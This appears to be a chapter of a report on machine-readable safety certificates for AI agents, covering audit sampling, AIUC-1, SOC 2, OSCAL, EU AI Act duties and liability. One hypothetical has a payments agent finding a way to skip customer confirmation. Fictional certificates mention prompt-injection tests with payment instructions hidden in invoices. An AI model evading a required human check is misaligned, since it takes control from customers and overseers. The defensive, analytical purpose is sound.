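Auditors need to sample when a person has to read the records. The fictional certificate requires customers to confirm the first payment to any new payee. If there were 4,000 such payments, the auditor might draw 60 at random and check what each customer saw and agreed to. Even if all 60 are in order, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%, or nearly 200 unconfirmed payments. Software could check all 4,000 for a recorded confirmation, and the auditor would then need the sample only to check whether those confirmations are real.

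A random sample can also miss a short-lived fault. If a faulty version ran for two days in a six-month period with steady traffic, a sample of 60 payments has about a 52% chance of including none from those two days. The auditor should therefore sample some payments from every version, however briefly it ran.

The certificate's claim about fees is based on 300 simulated chats in which the agent gave no wrong fees, which puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The auditor can repeat some of these chats to check that the company reported them correctly, but new questions are more informative because the company may have tuned the agent to the old ones.

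Suppose the auditor runs 100 new chats and finds two wrong fees. The claim could still be true, since an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would produce two or more failures in 100 chats about 26% of the time. But the combined record is now two failures in 400 chats, which supports an upper bound of only about 1.6%, so the evidence no longer establishes the claim. Five wrong fees in the 100 new chats would be much stronger evidence against the claim, since an agent with a 1% failure rate would produce five or more only about 0.3% of the time.

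**Exceptions.** An exception is a case in which a control didn't work as described. The auditor should report the exceptions in a separate signed file with a hash of the certificate. The file for one certificate might look like this:

```json
{
  "certificate_id": "example-0147",
  "certificate_hash": "sha256:2d8b...f014",
  "auditor": "Example Audit LLP",
  "period": {"from": "2026-12-01", "until": "2027-02-28"},
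  "tests": [
    {"covers": "L1",
     "method": "Every transfer in the bank's ledger",
     "items": 21480, "exceptions": 0},
    {"covers": "human_approval",
     "method": "Random sample of first payments to new payees",
     "items": 60, "exceptions": 3},
    {"covers": "C2",
     "method": "New fee questions, judged against the fee table",
     "items": 100, "exceptions": 2}
  ],
  "opinion": "qualified",
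  "reason": "Some first payments went out without confirmation",
  "signature": "MEYCIQ..."
}
```

A qualified opinion means that the company met the criteria except in the respects the auditor describes. Three exceptions in 60 suggest that between 1% and 14% of first payments went out without confirmation. The right opinion depends on the cause, so a program could not choose it from the exception count alone. If all three exceptions happened during a one-hour fault that the company noticed and repaired, the auditor might be satisfied with a note. If the agent had found a way to skip the confirmation, the auditor should probably conclude that the control failed.

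### AIUC-1

Of the three audits, AIUC-1 is the closest to an audit of a certificate, because it covers particular agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They include protection against malicious instructions and unauthorised actions, which a SOC 2 examination doesn't normally address.

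The auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs (Sensiba, 2026), while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

Schellman, which specialises in compliance audits, became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba received provisional accreditation that summer and full accreditation by November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service platform.

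Several certified products belong to the accounting industry. Fieldguide (2026) obtained a certificate for agents that help accountants perform audits, and KPMG (2026) obtained one for aIQ Capture, an internal platform that went through more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered made-up answers, high-risk subjects, harmful content and malicious instructions. The number of tests is a poor guide to how well the platform would resist a determined attacker, so a buyer should ask what the testers tried and how many attempts succeeded.

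A buyer also has to find out what an AIUC-1 certificate covers. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to submit and which tools, data flows and settings to include. He advises buyers to identify the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the auditor examined. A deployment's safety certificate would already list nearly all of these, so a vendor could give the file to the AIUC-1 auditor to define the scope. The AIUC-1 certificate could then refer to the file by its hash.

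Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, so a buyer who cares about these should ask for the tests behind them. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Even with quarterly retests, an agent that changes every week would have about 12 untested releases between retests.

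### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the framework, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that have them. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to write requirements its customers can meet, test leniently and fail few of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings.

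AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear losses caused by certified agents. This differs from the rating agencies, which didn't have to pay when a highly rated bond failed. An insurer could also use its insurance claims to find out which failures cost the most and improve its tests accordingly.

The reply works only for agents that AIUC insures. If a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, a careless test may damage AIUC's reputation, but AIUC won't have to pay a claim. Insurers can also profit from risky agents that a bank would reject, by limiting the policy or charging more. Some harms never lead to a claim, such as when an agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up. AIUC could make its case more convincing by publishing how many agents it has failed, what share of certified agents it insures,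 and how much it has paid out.

The auditors may not be fully independent. The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can be accredited by a separate body. Schellman gives clients "certification guidance" and also collects audit evidence, so a buyer should ask whether the auditor helped design any of the controls it examined.

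In October 2026, the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that they call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. The combination suits a bank, which needs to know both that the company protects its servers and that the agent resists malicious instructions. It may also bring more of the work under accountants' independence rules, but AIUC would still have the same incentives because of its several roles.

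### The proposed changes to SOC 2

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. According to the consultancy Tevora (2026), the 2017 criteria were still in force as of August 2026, with guidance last revised in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The AICPA has since published a draft of new criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data, disclosure of AI-generated output, training data management, and the risks of automated decisions.

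Points of focus are matters for the auditor to consider when applying a criterion, and a company doesn't have to satisfy each one separately. The point on prompt manipulation would probably lead an auditor to ask whether the company tests its agent against malicious instructions and acts on the results, but it wouldn't set a limit on how often the agent may obey such instructions. A certificate with a specific claim and test result would give the auditor something more definite to examine.

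Comments on the draft close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier. Until then, a bank can't assume that a SOC 2 report covers any of these AI risks.

In November, O'Bannon (2026) reported a second proposal in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. It concerns how a company describes the system under examination. A certificate's contents fit naturally in this part of the report. If the description lists the agent's model, tools and limits, a reader can see whether the auditor examined the agent or only the servers around it.

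### Audit files that software can read

The main precedent for exchanging audit material as data comes from computer security. The US standards agency NIST released version 1.0 of the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) in June 2021. It defines seven kinds of file, which can be in XML, JSON or YAML. Between them they cover the whole course of an audit, from the rules to the repairs:

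| OSCAL file | Contents | Counterpart for the bill-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A full list of possible controls | General rules for payments agents |
| Profile | The controls chosen for one kind of system, with their settings | The bank's selection, with the limit set at $1,000 |
| Component definition | How a reusable product can meet certain controls | The payment system supplier's description of its transfer block |
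| System security plan | How one particular system meets the chosen controls | The limits in the certificate, and what enforces each one |
| Assessment plan | What the assessor will test, and how | The list of tests and sample sizes |
| Assessment results | What the assessor found | The audit file with its exceptions |
| Plan of action and milestones | Known weaknesses, repairs and deadlines | A date for repairing the missing confirmations |

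Because the files refer to one another by identifier, software can trace a failed test to the control it concerns and list every system that relies on the same component. If an auditor found that the transfer block ignored currencies, the supplier could quickly identify every customer with the same problem. With PDF reports, someone would have to search the documents for those customers.

Splitting the material this way also shows who wrote what. The bank writes the profile, the company writes the plan for its system, and the auditor writes the results. The company then can't quietly lower the bank's requirement when describing how its system meets that requirement. A single certificate file mixes the three parties' material unless the issuer separates it.

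OSCAL is a format for security controls in general, so it has no ready-made list of rules for AI agents. It also allows long passages of prose. A company can write "we take appropriate measures to limit transfers" in the right field, and the file will be valid.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is the largest test of this approach. Under its older process, a provider of a moderate-risk service has to explain in writing how it meets more than 300 controls, which can take many hundreds of pages. In July 2024, the White House budget office gave federal agencies two years to make sure their compliance tools could read and produce OSCAL or a successor format.

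FedRAMP announced a more radical redesign, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Its stated aim was to check more than 80% of requirements automatically, without the provider writing any explanation. The first pilot covered low-risk services. Providers had to show that they met a shorter list of Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes such as strong login checks for every user, instead of describing each control at length. They supplied machine-readable evidence, which didn't have to be in OSCAL, and an independent assessor reviewed it. A second pilot, for moderate-risk services, began in late 2025.

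Any time saved under FedRAMP 20x is hard to attribute to machine-readable files alone, because the first pilot also shortened the list of requirements and let providers apply without a federal agency sponsor. Either change could speed up approval even if every document were still on paper. A fair test would give assessors the same requirements and the same systems, with the evidence as data in half the cases and as prose in the other half, and compare the hours spent and the faults found.

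FedRAMP's approach would suit the agent's transfer limit, which software can check every hour, better than its honesty, which still requires test conversations.

### When the report is hollow

Automation can also produce reports with no audit behind them. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports on anonymous articles published that year by a self-described former client of Delve, a start-up that sold AI-assisted compliance. The articles alleged that Delve had produced fake compliance reports and relied on auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign certification businesses. Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million, and some of its clients handled Americans' health data.

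Delve's founders deny the allegations. In an April video, they called the articles a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that the articles accused Delve of generating identical audit reports and fabricating evidence of security controls. Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Several clients announced that they were moving to competitors. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026), about another compliance start-up, also mentions the allegations. None of these outlets reported a finding by a court or regulator.

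The AICPA has described a similar problem in the wider market without accusing any particular company. Pawlicki says some technology vendors have allegedly promised clean opinions in advance and drafted boilerplate reports, which an accountant then signed without doing the work. She considers such reports worthless. She also thinks most companies hire credible auditors, and she welcomes tools that organise evidence or speed up genuine audits.

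Accountants who carry out SOC 2 examinations must undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026, which warns that inspecting a single examination is often not enough, because a copied report can look reasonable until it is compared with another. If a firm's timelines look too short or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may select about five examinations from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier years. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures suggest that the firm didn't adapt its work to each client.

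Machine-readable reports would make this comparison much easier, because software could compare all of a firm's reports instead of five. It would need to check transaction numbers, test times and evidence hashes, which shouldn't be the same for two companies. If the hash of one company's transfer log appears in another company's report, someone has almost certainly reused the file. Matching headings and standard wording are weaker evidence, because Delve's explanation about templates is plausible for them and reports in a common schema should look alike.

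A long run of perfect results is suspicious too. If one honest audit in five finds at least one exception, the chance that 50 unrelated audits in a row find none is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The true share may be lower, and a firm with unusually careful clients will find fewer exceptions. A clean run is therefore a reason to inspect the firm's work rather than proof of fraud.

The same tools also make forgery easier. A language model can write 60 convincing payment records with different names, amounts and times, and these would pass every comparison between reports. An auditor who sees only the supplier's dashboard can't tell a real payment record from an invented one, and therefore has to collect evidence from a source that the company and its software supplier can't edit, such as the bank's ledger. The AICPA's ethics staff warn accountants about contracts that give a tool supplier control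 over access to evidence.

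## Using the certificate to meet legal duties

No known law requires a machine-readable safety certificate for every deployed agent. The EU AI Act requires documents, logs and monitoring for some agents but leaves most of the formats open. California, New York and Illinois have laws on advanced AI that apply to model developers, not to companies that deploy agents. Vietnam's AI law requires companies to verify some systems, but according to Tuan and Sanyal, it doesn't specify how.

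The EU declaration of conformity is the nearest thing to a compulsory certificate. Article 47 of the AI Act requires a signed, machine-readable declaration for each high-risk system. In it, the company names the system, declares that it meets the Act's requirements and lists the standards applied. The declaration does not include limits on the agent's actions, test results or an expiry date, so a relying party would learn little from it about how an agent behaves. But a company that already has a safety certificate can reuse much of its content to meet the Act's other duties.

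### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for Annex I systems. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

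An agent lawfully on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption may be short for an agent that changes every week. A series of dated certificates would show what changed and when, though a person would have to decide whether a new prompt or a new model was a significant change.

Suppose a French retailer builds an agent on a rented model to sort job applications. The agent's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk, and recruitment is on the list of high-risk purposes. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, the agent stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* that this is because human involvement doesn't change the agent's purpose. The guidelines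 also treat connected agents as a single system when their actions together serve a high-risk purpose. If the retailer used one agent to read applications and another to rank them, a certificate for the reading agent alone would therefore not be enough.

The retailer may also have more duties than it expects. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) counts a company's first use of its own system as putting it into service. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists creating an agent that sifts CVs as one way a company can become a provider. The retailer is therefore both provider and deployer, even though it has never trained a model.

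The fictional bill-paying agent is probably not high-risk, because paying bills isn't one of the listed uses. Assessing customers' creditworthiness is a listed use, so an agent that does this is high-risk. Under the Act, an agent's purpose also depends on the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so the certificate alone can't settle the question. A certificate that limits an agent to household bills won't help a company whose website advertises the same agent for credit checks. A company outside the EU also has to comply if people use the agent's output in the EU.

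### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before releasing a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists nine groups of information that the documentation must contain, from a general description of the system to a plan for monitoring it after release. The required information includes test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, so the provider can add the reports behind a certificate's claims directly to the documentation.

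A certificate contains very little of the second group, which covers how the provider developed the system, including its design choices and training data. The retailer would have to get much of this from the model's developer. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) points out that such exchanges often involve confidential information and raise unanswered questions about trust and liability.

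Existing formats leave similar gaps. Mavračić labels each section of a Policy Card with codes for the matching clauses in the Act. The published mapping covers seven of the nine groups in Annex IV and omits the second, on development, and the fifth, on risk management. The validator requires each card to include at least one code for the Act. Because a code only refers to a clause, a card with the right codes can pass even if the company has written none of the documentation.

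### Logs, and the 90-day payments card

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after release, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods.

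The payments card that Mavračić published sets log retention to 90 days. If that agent counted as high-risk and an ordinary company ran it, the company would have to keep the logs for at least six months. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so the company should set the field to at least 184. The validator wouldn't catch the mistake, because it only checks that retention is at least as long as the 14-day interval between reviews. The published mapping wouldn't help either, since it has no codes for Articles 12, 19 or 26.

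The six-month minimum probably doesn't apply to this agent. The card covers payments in the UK, which is outside the EU, and initiating a payment isn't a listed high-risk use. The deployer is also a bank, and financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law. They may have to keep those records much longer. Emirdag, for example, cites a five-year period under the EU's rules on investment services. Mavračić's triage card is closer to a listed use, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage, and its year of logs would meet the minimum.

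A company can prevent this kind of mistake by adding another validator rule that rejects any high-risk deployment with a retention period below 184 days, unless the card cites another law that sets a different period. Someone with legal knowledge still has to decide whether the deployment is high-risk and whether six months is long enough for its purpose. For example, if rejected applicants have a year to challenge a decision, the retailer should keep the logs for at least that long.

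Keeping logs for long enough is little use if they omit important events. Emirdag maps signed action records to Articles 12 and 19, and warns that the mapping isn't a claim of compliance. The mapping describes Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging", but the article requires automatic recording and doesn't mention tampering. Emirdag's records would therefore exceed the Act's requirements on tampering, but because their inputs are hashed, an investigator couldn't use them to tell whether the retailer's agent treated two similar applicants differently.

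*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from poor oversight or confusion over who is responsible. The retailer's log might show that the agent gave an applicant a low score and that a recruiter clicked "reject" four seconds later. The log would be more useful if it also showed whether the recruiter had opened the application.

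### Conformity assessment and registration

In a conformity assessment, the provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body, which the authorities must have designated for this work. The retailer can use an independent safety certificate as evidence, but the certificate can't replace the assessment.

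The assessment would be easier with harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests. Once the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements. According to Data Protection Report, only three were available as drafts in May 2026, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, and most of the others were still in preparation. A company can't use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, because research that Golpayegani and colleagues cite found that standard insufficient for the Act's risk management rules.

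The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Golpayegani and colleagues complain that the boundary is unclear. The retailer can reduce the uncertainty by including planned changes in the original assessment. If that assessment covers replacing the model with a newer version that passes the same tests, the retailer has a good argument that the upgrade isn't a substantial modification. Adding a tool that rejects applicants without a recruiter's involvement would probably count as one.

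The provider also registers the system in an EU database. Public authorities must check the database before they use a high-risk system, and they can't use an unregistered one. An agent in a listed area may be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts applications into a common layout. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the agent, though the Digital Omnibus shortened the form. The purpose, tools and limits in a certificate are good evidence for this exemption.

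### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review experience with the system after release, so that the provider can correct problems. The Commission had the power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The Digital Omnibus removed that power and requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems start. Anyone who designs a certificate schema before the guidance is published should expect to revise its monitoring fields.

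Deployers have to monitor the system too. If the retailer has reason to think its agent presents a risk to applicants' health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and notify the authorities. Relying parties could learn of the suspension at once from the certificate's status file, but publishing the suspension there doesn't count as notifying the authorities.

A deployer also has to assign oversight of the system to trained people with the authority to carry it out. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as evidence. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state what they can decide and when they should intervene, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The approval field in the bill-paying agent's certificate isn't sufficient evidence, because a customer who confirms a payment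 isn't a trained overseer.

### From certificate fields to legal clauses

The table matches the fields of a certificate with the clauses they can help to meet. The matches are approximate, and a completed field doesn't satisfy a clause without the work listed in the last column.

| Certificate field | Clause in the AI Act | What people still have to write or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and intended use | Annex IV(1), Article 49 | Whether the system is high-risk, and why |
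| Covered version | Annex IV(1) and (6) | The reason for each change, and whether it is substantial |
| Limits and what enforces them | Annex IV(3) | Foreseeable harm that the limits don't prevent |
| Claims and test results | Annex IV(2)(g) and (4), Article 15 | Why these measures suit this use |
| Safety argument | Annex IV(5), Article 9 | The risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
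| Human approvals | Articles 14 and 26(2) | Who oversees the system, and what they may do |
| Log settings | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Which events to record, and for how long |
| Planned changes | Annex IV(2)(f), Article 43(4) | The expected effect of each change |
| Live measurements and status | Annex IV(9), Article 72 | The monitoring plan, and reports of incidents |
| Issuer and signature | Article 47 | The conformity assessment and the declaration |

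The certificate doesn't have to contain all of this material. The retailer could add a short entry that refers to the legal documents by their hashes:

```json
"eu_ai_act": {
  "role": ["provider", "deployer"],
  "high_risk": true,
  "basis": "Annex III, point 4: recruitment",
  "technical_documentation": {
    "version": "1.3", "file_hash": "sha256:b16c...93ae"},
  "declaration_of_conformity": {
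    "date": "2027-11-15", "file_hash": "sha256:60d2...e5f8"},
  "log_retention_days": 365
}
```

The hashes tie the certificate to one version of each document without putting confidential details in a public file.

### AI Cards

Golpayegani and colleagues designed AI Cards specifically for the Act. An AI Card describes one use of an AI system in a one-page visual summary for people and a more detailed file for software. Its nine sections cover general information, intended use, key components, data processing, human involvement, risks, quality, planned changes, and regulations and certification.

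The section on intended use describes a system in five parts. In the example, an invented tool called Proctify watches students through their webcams during online exams. The domain is education, the purpose is to detect suspicious behaviour, and the AI capability is facial analysis. The deployer is the institution that holds the exam, and the subjects are the students. The section on human involvement records whether the students know about the system and whether they can opt out, challenge a result or have it corrected. Few agent formats cover people who are affected by a system but don't use it, so the human involvement section would be useful in a safety certificate.

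The software version uses RDF, a web standard for storing information as three-part statements. One statement might link Proctify to the risk of false alarms for students who wear glasses, another might link that risk to discrimination, and a third might link the risk of false alarms to a measure such as testing on more varied data. Because the links have defined meanings, a regulator could search hundreds of cards for those that list a risk of discrimination but no measure against it. The search would not show whether a listed measure works.

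AI Cards are less suitable for recording what an agent may do. Their basic information includes a version, an issue date and a publisher, but no expiry date or signature. The cards also leave out organisational processes and detailed documentation of models and data, both of which the Act requires elsewhere. Proctify, the example system, only raises an alarm for a human instructor, so it doesn't test how well a card would describe an agent that acts through tools.

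The evidence that people find the cards useful is limited. In a survey of 23 students of law and data protection, the cards scored 66.3 out of 100 for usability, slightly below the 68 that researchers often treat as average for this scale. The students tended to agree that users would need technical help. All saw some value in the cards for communicating with authorities and among developers, but four saw none for communicating with the public. The team also worked from a version of the Act that predates the final text and the 2026 amendments, so anyone who adopts the format should check it against the current law.

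### Outside the EU

Vietnam's Law 134/2025/QH15 took effect in March 2026. Tuan and Sanyal report that it classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance due by September 2027. A Vietnamese bank may therefore have to verify a payments agent that would probably not be high-risk in the EU. A certificate's test results could help with that verification, but the bank should check the law and its implementing rules before choosing a format.

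Singapore's IMDA framework for agentic AI is guidance, not law. It recommends assessing an agent's risks in advance and limiting its access, which are also the first steps in writing a certificate. Emirdag notes that in November 2025 Singapore's financial regulator proposed AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover agents, so banks there have reason to watch for the final version.

In the United States, NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. According to Tuan and Sanyal, it covers identity, security and interoperability. A common identity standard would help a relying party match a certificate to the agent that presents it, but NIST's standards bind a company only if a law, regulator or contract requires them. Six national cyber agencies also issued joint, non-binding guidance on agents in May 2026.

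The American state laws are binding, but they apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require independent audits. A shop that rents a model for its refund agent has no such duties under these laws. Its certificate can cite the developer's framework as evidence about the model, but the framework doesn't show whether the shop's own $200 refund limit works.

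### What a certificate does for liability

When an agent causes harm, who pays depends on the law and the contracts between the companies, not on the certificate. If Tuan and Sanyal's Vietnamese screening agent had missed its two sanctions matches in live use, the country's anti-money-laundering law would have made the bank liable, not the vendor. A certificate from the vendor wouldn't have changed the bank's duty to the authorities, but it might have helped the bank recover its losses from the vendor if the contract bound the vendor to the certificate's claims.

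The contract should therefore specify which entries are promises. "The agent gave no wrong fees in 300 test chats" describes a past test, and it stays true even if the agent misleads a customer the next day. "The payment system blocks every transfer above $1,000" is much closer to a guarantee. If a customer loses $1,500 in one transfer, the bank can show that this statement was false. A company that isn't willing to pay for such failures should state what it tested and not claim to cover every case.

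Either side can use the certificate in a dispute over whether the company was careless. Its dated record of limits, tests and approvals can show that the company took reasonable care, but it can also show that the company knew about the ban on splitting payments and never tested it, or kept the agent running after the certificate expired. An independent issuer that signed without doing the work it described may also face a claim, depending on its contract and on whether local law lets outsiders rely on its signature.

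A revised EU directive on product liability will make such records more important. It covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer physical injury or property damage won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include test reports and logs, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose bill-paying agent sends $900 to a thief would have to rely on banking law, the contract or other national rules.

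## Deciding whether to rely on someone else's certificate

A bank that admits a payments agent because of a bad certificate may have to bear the loss itself. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a supplier's certifications are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A relying party therefore needs its own checks. The cheapest come first, because a failure there makes the rest unnecessary:

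1. Is the signature good, and is the certificate still valid? Software checks the signature, the dates and the status file.
2. Does the certificate cover this agent for this use? The version, tools, limits, customers and country all have to match.
3. Who issued it, and who paid? A vendor's own signature can be enough for a refund agent, but not for one that empties accounts.
4. What did the testers test, and who were they? Each result needs a number of trials, a number of failures and a named tester.
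5. What is missing? The relying party should list the worst things the agent could do to it, then look for a limit or a test for each.

A website or another agent has a second or less to decide, which is only enough time for the first two checks. Its owner should settle the others in advance by listing which issuers and tests to accept for each kind of action. An insurer has weeks to read the file, but a 90-day certificate will expire long before a 12-month policy does, so the policy should require a valid certificate on the day of the loss.

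### A plausible certificate with three flaws

Suppose a building company wants an agent to read its suppliers' invoices and pay them. The vendor sends this certificate (again, everything is fictional):

```json
{
  "certificate_id": "example-2290",
  "issuer": "Example Assurance Ltd",
  "paid_by": "Example Invoices Inc (vendor)",
  "deployment": "Invoice agent for business customers, United States",
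  "covered_version": {"model": "model-y 2.3"},
  "tools": ["read_invoice", "draft_payment"],
  "claims": [
    {"id": "C1",
     "property": "Ignores payment instructions hidden in invoices",
     "result": {"pass_rate": 0.98},
     "tested_by": "Example Assurance Ltd"}
  ],
  "valid": {"from": "2026-10-01", "until": "2026-12-30"},
  "signature": "MEUCIF..."
}
```

The signature is good, the dates are current, and an outside body ran the tests. A busy buyer might stop there. A more careful one writes down what it needs, so that a program can compare the two files:

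```json
{
  "tools_needed": ["read_invoice", "send_payment"],
  "model_in_use": "model-y 2.5",
  "required_in_every_result": ["trials", "failures"]
}
```

| Flaw | How a program finds it | How a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The scope is narrower than the use | `send_payment` is not among the certified tools | The certified agent only drafts payments |
| The model version is out of date | 2.3 and 2.5 differ | The vendor's release notes announce an upgrade in November |
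| The pass rate has no sample size | The result has no `trials` field | "98% of how many?" |

The scope is the most serious problem. The issuer tested an agent whose mistakes an employee could catch before any money left the account, and the building company wants one that pays by itself. The program detects this mismatch only because both files use the same names for tools. It would wrongly approve a tool called `draft_payment` that sends every draft after an hour, so a person should ask what each tool does.

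The version check is only as reliable as the evidence of which model is running, such as hardware attestation or a statement from the model's provider. If the model has changed since certification, the certificate contains no evidence about the new model, which may well be safer than the old one.

A pass rate of 98% could mean 49 passes in 50 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate above 10%, or 980 in 1,000, which puts the failure rate at about 3% or less. Even a true failure rate of 2% is poor protection against a criminal who can send 50 doctored invoices.

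The building company could still use the vendor's agent to draft payments and have an employee send them, which would bring the use back within the certified scope. Meanwhile, the vendor can have version 2.5 tested and supply the missing numbers.

### P3P, a declaration that browsers read

The web has already tried machine-readable declarations on a large scale. W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002 to let browsers compare a website's privacy policy with the user's preferences. A website described its practices in a detailed file, choosing from fixed lists of 17 kinds of data, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five retention periods. It could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes that summarised its use of cookies (small files that websites store in a visitor's browser). For example, the code TAI meant the site used data to customise the current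 visit, and IND meant it might keep data indefinitely.

Microsoft gave websites a strong reason to take part. By default, Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 blocked third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site the user is visiting, unless they came with a satisfactory compact policy. Advertising networks depended on these cookies. But the browser only checked for combinations of codes classed as unsatisfactory. It ignored invalid codes and didn't check whether required ones were missing.

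In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) used software to check compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid, missing and contradictory codes, and found errors on 11,176 sites (34%). Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98% of the faulty policies. Amazon's consisted of one invented code, AMZN, and Facebook's had consisted of HONK a year earlier. The incomplete policy "CAO PSA OUR" appeared 2,756 times. Microsoft's support website had recommended it as a way around Internet Explorer's cookie blocking.

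Some errors were accidental, such as OPT for OTP, and a few hosting companies repeated one mistake across many sites. Counting each distinct policy once per domain lowers the error rate to 24%. But software could catch only errors of form, and another 4,360 sites had a policy whose codes were all valid. That policy matched one from a blog post, whose author promised that it would get a cookie past any privacy setting. Leon and colleagues examined 30 of these sites by hand. They could find no privacy policy on half of them, and on the rest the privacy policy did not match the codes.

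Nobody was checking whether P3P declarations were true. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) leaves that to laws and self-regulation. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, knew of no public enforcement action based on one by June 2012. A company could publish a false policy without penalty, while an honest one could get its cookies blocked. W3C retired the 1.1 specification in 2018.

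### When software accepts and nobody reads

A bank's software could easily repeat Internet Explorer's mistake by rejecting a certificate only when it finds a forbidden value, which lets a vendor pass by leaving the field out. The software should reject any certificate with a missing or unknown entry. Leon and colleagues expected stricter browser checks to reduce the errors they had counted, but thought that errors harder to detect might then increase. Similarly, a vendor that has to report the number of trials may make up a figure.

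Somebody therefore has to read at least some of the files. A sensible rule is to let software accept certificates without human review for actions the bank can undo, such as reading a bill, and to require a person to review the first certificate from each vendor and any wider permission. A person should also read a random sample of the certificates the software accepted.

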